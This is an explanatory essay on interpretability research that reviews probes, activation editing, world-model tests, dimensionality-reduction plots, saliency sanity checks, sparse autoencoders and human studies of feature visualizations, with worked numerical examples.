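| Mine (+1) | Black (+1) | +1 | Black |
| Yours (−1) | White (−1) | +1 | Black |
| Mine (+1) | White (−1) | −1 | White |
| Yours (−1) | Black (+1) | −1 | White |

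A linear probe can only multiply each number by a fixed weight and add the results. The entries in each column cancel across the two black rows, and also across the two white rows. Whatever weights the probe uses, its average score for black discs equals its average score for white ones, so it can't separate them. A nonlinear probe can compute something like the product of the numbers.

The accuracy of the linear color probe fits this explanation. About 47 percent of squares are empty on average over a 60-move game. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be right on 47 + 53/2 = 73.5 percent of squares, and Nanda and colleagues measured about 75 percent.

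Both groups had measured the network correctly, but whether the representation was linear depended on which property they looked for. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", giving the example of a network that calculates gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. Someone probing for distance would call this representation nonlinear, while someone with Newton's formula in mind would look for the squared distance and call it linear.

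The choice of labels also affects how impressive a score is. Garg's baseline for Othello was a predictor that assigned each disc to the player who placed it and never flipped any. It was right on about 80 percent of squares with either set of labels. The linear color probe did worse, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, the linear probe closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

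### Editing the board

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe read one square differently, for example E6 as black instead of white. They then let the network finish its calculation. If it used the board, its predicted moves should be the legal ones for the edited position. They counted each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Judged against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

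The edits worked just as well on positions that no legal game could reach, with an average of 0.06 errors. This is the most convincing part of the experiment because the network could not have seen those positions in training, so it could not have gotten them right by memorizing links between lists of moves and replies.

Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for a square to the residual stream and got an average of 0.10 errors. The same direction could therefore be used to read the board and to change it. Unlike the evidence for the Llama-2 map, this result meets Harding's condition that altering the activations should be able to make a network misrepresent something.

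### A board made of local rules

The edits don't show how the network computes the board. A person would update the board after every move, but the network can't replay a game that way because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe can recover the board even from a network with one layer.

Later researchers found neurons that follow narrow rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe one that becomes active when a player has just played A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. This is often correct, since a move at A4 often captures discs along that line. If the move captured discs in another direction instead, other parts of the network must correct the error.

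Singh and colleagues tried to describe every neuron this way. They fitted decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the position. In layer 5, the trees predicted activation well (R² above 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

The researchers then removed the neurons whose rules linked a move's legality to a particular line of discs. Away from the center of the board, the probability of that move fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions where the line was present, compared with 0.8 percent of positions where a different line made the same move legal. This roughly tenfold difference supports the rules. But the effect was this strong in fewer than one in ten positions with the line, so the network must have other ways to find legal moves.

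*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites similar work as evidence of a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. The two descriptions conflict only if a world model has to be a single general procedure. The decision trees test which squares are mine, yours or empty, so their rules refer to the board. A network could work out the state of the board with hundreds of local rules and then use that state to choose moves.

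The network may not always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. Most of the remaining empty squares may be legal by then, so a shortcut could be enough. Editing the board in the network's activations still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both the board and a shortcut.

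A general procedure that flips discs correctly should work in any position, whereas a collection of local rules should fail mostly in rare positions that none of them covers.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model. The similarity shows that the result is not specific to one network, but seven models trained on the same game could also have learned similar local rules.

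### Behavior when the route changes

A researcher can also test for a world model without looking inside the network, most obviously by checking whether its next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this test is weak. Its example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players keep going until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

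Researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The network trained on shortest routes nearly always predicted a legal turn, and a probe could find the current intersection 91 percent of the time. Judged by probe accuracy, as the Llama-2 map was, this network represented the city very well. But it scored 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it allowed the same onward routes after two different routes to the same intersection.

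The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the routes generated by their best network, which was trained on random journeys. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Because the reconstruction method could itself have distorted the map, they also applied it to correct routes with errors added at the same rate as the network's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could not explain the strange streets.

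The missing map mattered when the researchers forced detours. Without detours, 99 percent of the journeys from the network trained on shortest routes were valid. This fell to 69 percent when each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced by another legal one, and to 8 percent when that chance was 10 percent. The network trained on random journeys did far better, with 97 percent of its journeys valid even when half the turns were replaced.

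On the same tests, the most famous Othello-GPT, trained on random games, treated different move sequences leading to the same position alike and played almost perfectly after forced changes. It had both a readable board and coherent behavior. A version trained on championship games failed immediately, though the two had looked similar on the older tests, so a readable board does not guarantee coherent behavior.

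The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues was less favorable. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, retrained networks on a few examples and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that led to the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and one starting from random weights scored 0.71. The trained networks also tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. The researchers concluded that the networks recover just enough of the board to find legal moves.

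The 2025 result doesn't overturn the editing experiments, because it is better evidence about what a network reuses than about what it contains. Its test is stricter, and a network with an accurate board could fail it. The network might also hold other information, such as the order of the moves, and rely on that instead when it learns a new task from a few examples. The new networks may also have been worse than the original, since their top moves were legal only about 90 percent of the time.

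The same study trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and the network predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Accurate predictions alone can't show that a network has learned about gravity, since Kepler predicted orbits from geometry before Newton explained the forces. When Vafa and colleagues retrained the network to predict forces, the formula that best fitted its answers was nonsensical and differed for each of five sets of solar systems. The dispute has since moved to why this happened. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason unclear and looks for it in inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a network prefer some solutions over others.

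### Flat plots of many dimensions

Many plots of activations come from t-SNE or UMAP, which, unlike the probe behind the world map, need no labels. Both methods move dots around a page until close neighbors in activation space are also close on the page. Longer distances have little influence on the result, so the gap between two clusters may mean very little. t-SNE also adjusts what counts as close to how crowded each area is, which can make a tight group and a loose one look the same size.

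A flat plot can't always preserve the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. At most three points on a page can all be the same distance apart. The best arrangement of four is a square, whose diagonals are 1.41 times as long as its sides. With 10,000 points, the most distant pair must be at least 99 times as far apart as the closest pair, because keeping the points separated spreads them across the page. Yet the distances between 10,000 random points in a space of 4,096 dimensions are all within a few percent of the same value, so a flat plot of them has to show large differences that aren't in the data.

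*The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) made this argument about plots that arrange cells by the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter wrote a program that could force the cells into any outline, including an elephant. By standard measures, the elephant preserved the structure of the data about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Simpler projections can also mislead. Li and colleagues used principal components to plot the weights of their Othello probes, with one dot per square and lines between neighboring squares. The plots for the trained networks resembled a board, but so did a more jumbled plot for an untrained network. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the trained networks had learned the board's layout.

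### Curves and steering

Researchers often find curves in such plots, including the rings in the adding networks. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) tests one such curve with an intervention. The researchers trained a network to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. When they plotted its activations for images of the car in different positions, the dots formed a curve, ordered by the car's position.

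The string alone is not much evidence, because any network that responds smoothly to its input will trace out a curve when only the car's position changes, even if its weights are random. Goodfire therefore fitted a curve to the dots, moved the activations along it and looked at the images the network predicted. The car moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions instead, the images became garbled or the car jumped to a different place.

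For example, suppose the car's positions are represented on a semicircle, with the left hilltop at (−1, 0), the bottom of the valley at (0, 1) and the right hilltop at (1, 0). The midpoint of the straight line between the hilltops is (0, 0), which is not on the curve and doesn't correspond to any position of the car.

The failure of the straight line is more informative than the success of the fitted curve. Every point on the curve is close to the activations for some real image, so we would expect the network to handle it well under almost any theory. But if the network stored position as an amount along one direction, the halfway point on the line should have shown the car halfway between the two positions. It didn't, which is evidence against that theory, at least for this small network. But in Othello-GPT, moving the activations along a straight line worked very well, perhaps because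 a disc has only two possible owners, with nothing in between to represent.

Goodfire also shows how two tools can give very different pictures of the same activations. In a language model, the researchers found a curve along which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". A sparse autoencoder split the same curve into more than 20 features, labeled as responding to things such as words beginning with "Hor" or descriptions of triangles. The curve is easier to understand, but the post reports no steering test for it, so it is unclear whether the model uses the order when it chooses a rhyme.

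## Control experiments: what the tools show when the answer is known

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so no picture of it can be evidence of learning. If a tool produces much the same picture from a trained network and a random one, researchers have no reason to credit the picture to training. A random network is the easiest test case with a known answer. Researchers can also test a tool on a machine that people designed, or on data in which they planted the features themselves. In experiments of all these kinds, popular tools have produced plausible pictures when they shouldn't have, although critics have found that some of the experiments can mislead too.

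### Heat maps of scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made heat maps of photographs with the image classifier Inception v3. They then replaced its weights with random numbers one layer after another, from the output layer down until every layer was random, and made new maps at each stage. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels on a set of handwritten digits, so that a 0 might be labeled "7", and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of these labels. The network did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains how a network connects images with labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

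The simplest maps show the gradient, which is how much the output changes when each pixel changes very slightly. These maps changed a great deal in both tests. Guided backpropagation also calculates the gradient, but it discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner outlines. Its maps did not change when the weights were scrambled, even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. A viewer can easily mistake such a map for an explanation, because a classifier might well use the outline of a bird.

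Some other maps multiply the gradient by each pixel's brightness, and these looked similar after scrambling but were numerically very different. Suppose four neighboring pixels have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 0.9, where the zeros are black background and the rest is part of a digit. If the gradients are 3, −2, 2 and 1, the map is 0, 0, 2 and 0.9. Random gradients of −1, 4, −2 and 3 give 0, 0, −2 and 2.7. The digit still stands out from the background, even though one of its pixels now counts against the answer. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from before and after scrambling remained fairly similar if they ignored the signs, but if they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. A person looking at a map that shows only the strength of each pixel's contribution would miss the changes in sign.

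*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found a similar pattern. All the methods that did not modify the gradient calculation were sensitive to random weights.

### Objections to the scrambling test

A map can also look the same for a trained network and a random one because it is right for both. Yona and Greenfeld's *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may do so too, because there is nothing else to highlight.

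Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which they knew what the map should show. They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and neither map resembled the one from a random network. The method also passed a test on pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the label. So its maps depend on the network's weights, at least in some tasks. The plain gradient passed these tests as well, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that such checks may be too weak to choose between methods.

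Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different flaw. The test gives maps higher scores the more they change. A map of pure noise changes completely every time, so it scores very well despite containing no information. Gradient maps of deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why they did so well.

Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should sometimes stay partly the same after scrambling. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, so the lake should be blank on the map before and after someone scrambles the upper layers. In networks with residual connections, information can also travel around a scrambled layer. When the researchers scrambled a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for 1,000 kinds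 of object remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

They also compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map marked as important and measuring the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation clearly did better than the plain gradient on this test, though it had done worse on the scrambling test.

These objections weaken the case for rejecting a method outright because it failed the scrambling test. But if a fully random network produces the same map as the trained one, a viewer learns nothing about the trained network from that map, whether the method ignored the weights or the image had only one object to highlight.

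### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, made random versions whose weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones, and trained autoencoders on both. For 100 directions from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description based on the words that activated the direction. It then tried to judge from the description which of the marked words in a text activated that direction.

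In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. The researchers also ran a trained model in which each word, such as "river", received a new random embedding every time it appeared. Scores for that model fell almost to chance, so the scoring method could produce low scores.

A likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word consistently. "River" always enters as the same list of numbers, and the random layers alter it in much the same way each time. An autoencoder can find a direction that matches the result, and the label "the word river" will describe that direction accurately, though the network has learned nothing about rivers. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in small experiments that random layers can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open how much each effect contributes.

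The standard scores missed a difference between the trained and random models. The researchers used entropy to measure how widely each direction's activation was spread over different tokens. A direction active only on "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more general ideas. In the random models, most directions stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Entropy is only a rough measure of generality. A direction that responded equally to eight unrelated words would also score 3 bits, and the version with new random embeddings had high entropy throughout.

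The problem was also less severe in small models. Random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored noticeably worse than random versions of the larger ones, and the same kind of score had separated trained from random weights in the one-layer model of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found something of value in a trained model, not that they find nothing of value there.

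### Planted features and frozen directions

Random networks can show that a high score is too easy to get, but not whether an autoencoder has found the right features. Testing that requires knowing what the features are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) invented 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. They generated artificial activations by adding about 20 features at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct number to use at once.

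When all 3,200 features were equally common, an autoencoder called TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, which shows that they could be found. A close relative, BatchTopK, recovered only 3. TopK keeps a fixed number of entries for every input, whereas BatchTopK only has to meet that number on average. BatchTopK's reconstructions still explained about 67 percent of the variation in the activations, which researchers would usually consider fairly good, so the reconstruction score did not reveal that it had missed nearly all the features.

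In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four autoencoders explained about 71 percent of the variation, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 8 percent of features account for more than half of all the activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the data fairly well without finding most of the rest.

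Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations, mainly from the language model Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder has an encoder, which sets how active each entry is, and a decoder, which holds the direction each entry adds. They froze one of these two parts at random values and trained the other. In a looser version, the decoder's directions could move during training, but each had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, where 1 means identical.

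The loosely frozen autoencoders came close to the fully trained ones on every test. In one comparison they explained 79 percent of the variation, compared with 85 percent for the fully trained ones, and in another their descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. They also worked about as well for editing facts, such as changing a model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer for which language Parisians speak.

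"Loosely frozen" leaves a lot of room for learning, though. A direction that overlaps its starting point by 0.8 can still overlap a real feature by 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far more than the overlap of about 0.02 typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space. The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison, and they were clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining 58 to 60 percent of the variation.

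Random encoders did surprisingly well on one test, however. For a concept such as positive reviews, the researchers picked the entry that best separated examples from non-examples. With a random encoder, the best entry was right 65 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the fully trained autoencoder and 50 percent for guessing. With 73,728 entries to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck. Finding one entry that matches a concept is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has isolated that concept, unless the researcher also reports how well the best entry from a random encoder does.

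Korznikov and colleagues seem right to describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders rather than of autoencoders themselves. Their artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones, so the 7 to 9 percent does not estimate what share of features autoencoders recover from a language model.

### A microprocessor with a known design

Random networks and artificial data are simple compared with a machine that does something useful. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on their work was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*,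 *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, and sends signals that switch on the circuits for addition. It then stores the result and reads the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether someone who didn't know this could discover it using standard methods.

One method sorted the transistors into types by their connections, as anatomists sort nerve cells. It produced tidy groups, some with recognizable functions, such as holding the chip's current state. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not reveal how the chip carries out an instruction.

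Jonas and Kording also removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for only one or two of the games. Even a transistor necessary only for *Donkey Kong* isn't specific to that game, because transistors carry out simple steps that any program can use. For example, if one game adds large numbers that require carrying a digit and the others don't, removing a transistor that handles the carry would stop only that game.

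This result shows how interventions, which are often the best evidence available, can be misinterpreted. These were perfectly clean and correctly showed which parts each game needed, but it would be a mistake to name a part after the behavior that fails without it. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Researchers who study neural networks can often arrange this, because they choose the inputs. However, Méloux and colleagues mention that when someone removes part of a network, other parts may compensate, so a part that is normally important can look unnecessary.

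### Two attention maps with the same output

Many older language networks gave each word in a text an attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and took the weighted average of the words' activations. Researchers often colored the words by weight and presented the result as an explanation of the network's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this by changing the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

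In one example, a network scored a film review 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is strongly negative. The attention map highlighted "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace found a very different set of attention weights that highlighted "was" and produced the same score. Shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006.

They also compared the weights with two other estimates of each word's importance, the gradient and the effect of deleting the word. The average correlation with the gradient was 0.37 on a large set of film reviews, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and about 0.1 on articles about hockey and baseball. In simpler networks that processed each word separately before averaging, it was about 0.65 on both the reviews and the articles.

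The difference between the two kinds of network suggests an explanation. The main networks read the whole text in both directions before applying attention, so the activations at every word could already encode whether the whole review is positive or negative. Suppose the activations at "what", "waste" and "was" each correspond to a score of −4. Any weights that add up to 1 then give an average of −4. In a network that processes words separately, the scores might be 0, −12 and 0. Equal weights would also give −4, but putting all the weight on "was" would give 0.

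Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, so the network might never have produced the alternative map. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different attention. This is a fairer comparison because a single set of parameters has to produce the alternative maps for every review. They also proposed using a small diagnostic network to test whether a set of weights is meaningful. If the original weights help this network more than invented ones do, they contain information about the text, even if the original network could have made the same predictions without them.

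According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accepted the correlation results but concluded that the earlier work "does not disprove the usefulness of the attention mechanism for interpretability". Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. The network did use the original weights, just as a woman who drove home over a bridge did take the bridge, even if there was also a tunnel. But Jain and Wallace are right that the film-review map doesn't show that "waste" made the network call the review negative, since the score would have been the same with the emphasis on "was".

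### Whether optimized images take the usual route

Feature visualization raises a similar question, because an optimized image might activate a neuron through different paths in the network than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They used the neurons in its last layer because each one corresponds to a labeled kind of object, so it was clear what each should detect.

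They generated an image for each of these neurons, ran it through the network and recorded the activations in every earlier layer. They then correlated these activations with those from photographs of the same kind of object. They scaled the result so that 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same kind of object, such as two cats, and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different kinds, such as a cat and an airplane. For example, if two cats had a correlation of 0.5, a cat and an airplane 0.2, and a cat and the generated cat image 0.23, the score would be (0.23 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.1.

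The score was close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers, meaning that activations from a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those from a photograph of a pizza as to those from the optimized cat image. The score rose in the last third, but Geirhos and colleagues note that similar activations there don't prove that the network processed the images through the same steps.

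The researchers' conclusion that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images is too strong as a general claim. An image with strange colors and textures could activate different neurons in the early layers than a natural image does and still correctly show that a later neuron responds to whiskers, and the researchers accept that low-level differences would be fine. The low scores in the middle layers are a more serious problem, because neurons there respond to parts of objects, which a good picture of a cat should share with a real cat. The experiment also covered only last-layer neurons, so it doesn't show how well the method works for a neuron like 4e:55.

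The test would be a good check on newer methods, such as the adjusted constraints that Cammarata's team used, but a high score would not guarantee that the picture was a good guide to the neuron. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make a unit's visualization unrelated to its ordinary role. They recommend getting ideas from visualizations and confirming them with other evidence.

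### Explanations as statistical estimates

As a general remedy for these failures, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, like the measured effect of a drug. A researcher would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation she will consider and how she will measure error. She would then report the best explanation, its uncertainty and how it compares with stated alternatives.

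The dead salmon was an easy case because a standard correction removes most of the false discoveries. A researcher who tests 1,000 points in a brain and accepts any result that chance would produce 5 percent of the time should expect about 50 of them. The correction doesn't help when a random network really does contain the information, as it did in Heap and colleagues' study.

For those cases, Méloux and colleagues recommend running the whole analysis on many randomly altered copies of the network. The best choice of copies depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a probe is right 80 percent of the time on the real network, and at least as accurate on 3 of 100 random copies. The estimated probability of doing this well without any training is (3 + 1) / (100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the estimate above zero. With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or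 just under 0.05, so the test doesn't have to take much computation.

| What the researcher changes | What a clear difference from the original would suggest |
|---|---|
| Shuffles the labels the probe learns from | The probe did not get its score by fitting noise |
| Randomizes all the weights | The result depends on something the network learned |
| Randomizes all the weights except the embeddings | The later layers add to what the embeddings already contain |
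| Rotates the activations | The result depends on the directions of individual neurons |
| Uses a copy from early in training | The pattern developed later in training |

In a test of the method on BERT, probes predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 random versions of the network. Words such as "terrible" presumably remain recognizable after passing through random layers, so a probe can use them. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random versions. The probes' success at the other layers is therefore no evidence that training put the information there, though those layers may still contain it.

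They also repeated part of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment on a much smaller model, Pythia-160m. A probe on the embeddings alone predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers did somewhat better. The difference in the final layers was about 25 times the typical variation among the random versions, so it was almost certainly real. But it was small compared with the contribution of the embeddings, which already held most of this model's map.

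Méloux and colleagues distinguish several ways an explanation can go wrong. The researcher may have too little data, or none of the explanations she considered may fit well. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, which mathematicians study as the problem of identifiability. She may also have measured something other than what she claims, for example by reporting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network uses the information. Comparisons with random copies help mainly with this last problem, but even if a probe does much better on the real network than on the copies, the network may not use the information.

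A researcher can still choose questions that favor the explanation she likes. Méloux and colleagues accept this and ask her to report the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. They also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. This is sensible, because requiring 100 random networks before anyone could mention an interesting neuron would discourage exploration. They don't exempt practical uses. If neurons seem to detect harmful text, for example, it is still worth checking how well neurons from a random network would detect it.

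### Choosing a control for two rival theories

Comparing trained networks with random ones can show that a pattern comes from training, but it may not help us choose between two theories of what the network learned. Suppose a pattern appears in 90 percent of trained networks and 1 percent of random ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 in favor of the view that training produced it. But if theories A and B both predict the pattern in 90 percent of trained networks, the likelihood ratio between A and B is 1.

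The cats and cars in the pictures of neuron 4e:55 would almost certainly disappear if someone randomized InceptionV1's weights. The pictures would therefore pass the control, but both of Cammarata's theories about the neuron predict that they would.

A more useful control would be a pair of networks, one built with a V detector and the other with a neuron that combines separate cat and car features. A researcher could generate optimized images for both neurons and test whether people could tell the two sets apart without being told which was which. If they couldn't, the optimized images of 4e:55 should not count as evidence for either theory. If they could, the researcher would know which details to look for in the images of 4e:55, provided her networks were enough like InceptionV1.

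## Experiments on the people who read the pictures

If a picture tells people something true about a neuron, it should help them predict how the neuron will respond to images they haven't seen. Researchers can check these predictions by running the images through the network. They can also show people examples picked at random and count how often they find a theme anyway.

### Predicting a neuron's response

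Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran such a test on InceptionV1. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants were right 82 percent of the time when the example images were optimized. When shown real photographs instead, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, they were right 92 percent of the time and answered nearly four seconds faster.

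In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 91 percent to 72 percent. People who knew this kind of network well did not perform significantly differently from people who didn't. We might expect a difference if experts' theories strongly affected how they read these images, but the groups were small, and the researchers did not sort the experts by theory.

A participant can also pass this test without knowing what the neuron detects. Suppose the guide for 4e:55 shows cats and cars, and the new photographs show a cat and a bookshelf. Someone who thinks the neuron detects V shapes will choose the cat, and so will someone who thinks it responds to both cats and cars. A high score therefore shows that the images help people recognize similar images, but not that they lead people to the right theory.

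Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a task closer to an intervention. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the neuron more. Someone who has learned from a neuron's feature visualization that it responds to dogs' eyes should expect a square over the eyes to matter more than one over the grass.

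| Guide | Which new photograph activates the neuron? | Which covered copy activates it more? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50 percent | 60 percent |
| Optimized images | 82 percent | 67 percent |
| Photographs | 92 percent | 66 to 67 percent |

The guides helped only a little with the second task. A rule that ignored the neuron and always chose the copy with the main object still visible was right 63 percent of the time. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants. These results count against the claim that optimized images give people special insight into what causes a neuron to respond. But the square had a fixed size, so it often could not cover exactly the part of the photograph that mattered.

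The 2021 study also measured how often participants agreed with one another, using a score that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average scores were at most 0.40. If chance agreement is 50 percent, a score of 0.40 means that two people agree on 70 percent of trials. People who used optimized images agreed relatively little, which could have been because they saw different things in the images or because they were guessing. If two people are each right 67 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only about 56 percent of trials (0.67² + 0.33²).

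### Larger networks and weaker activations

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on nine image models. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 randomly selected units, most of them neurons in the sense used here. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images, others on about a million. With photographs as the guide, people scored around 80 percent on every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

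One reason to expect an improvement was that a larger model has more neurons, so it might not need to store several features in each. The result is some evidence against this expectation, but larger models may learn more features. A neuron could also have a single function that people find hard to recognize, such as detecting pose.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by using less extreme photographs, such as one that activated the neuron more strongly than 99 percent of the others did. Accuracy fell sharply when people had photographs as a guide, and almost to chance when they had optimized images. So people had learned what the neuron's strongest activations looked like, but not much about the rest of its behavior.

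Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether using harder photographs was unfair, since weaker activations might come from a different function of the neuron. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest ones, and concluded that the harder photographs tested the same behavior. This inference is reasonable but not decisive, because a neuron that responded strongly to cars and moderately to cats could also produce a smooth distribution if both responses varied a good deal.

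This test would be a useful check on Cammarata's finding that nearly all last-layer neurons in his retrained InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Participants who knew nothing of his theory could try to predict how the neurons respond to photographs, including those that produce extreme responses and those that produce middling ones. Their scores would not depend on his judgment of what counts as interpretable.

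### Finding patterns in sentences

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested readers more directly in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which Sharkey and colleagues cite. They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. Those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had searched only one collection could have formed a clear and confident view of the neuron that the other two contradicted.

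The researchers annotated sets of ten sentences themselves to find out how much of this came from the readers. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained those for a random direction, and some contained random sentences from the collection. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
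|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for 25 neurons | 80 percent | 8 percent | 12 percent |
| Top sentences for 33 random directions | 82 percent | 18 percent | 0 percent |
| 29 random sets | 14 percent | 38 percent | 48 percent |

At least one annotator found a pattern in 52 percent of the random sets. This is good evidence that readers can supply a pattern themselves, or at least make too much of a coincidence. Annotators reported from about 0.6 to 1.6 patterns per set, although they did not all judge the same sets. Having two people judge each set independently was a useful safeguard that reduced the rate for random sets to 14 percent.

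The table also shows that both annotators found patterns about six times as often in a neuron's top sentences as in random sentences, so a pattern is fairly good evidence that the sentences have something in common. But they found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. The likelihood ratio is 80/82, or about 1, so a pattern is almost no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit rather than an arbitrary direction.

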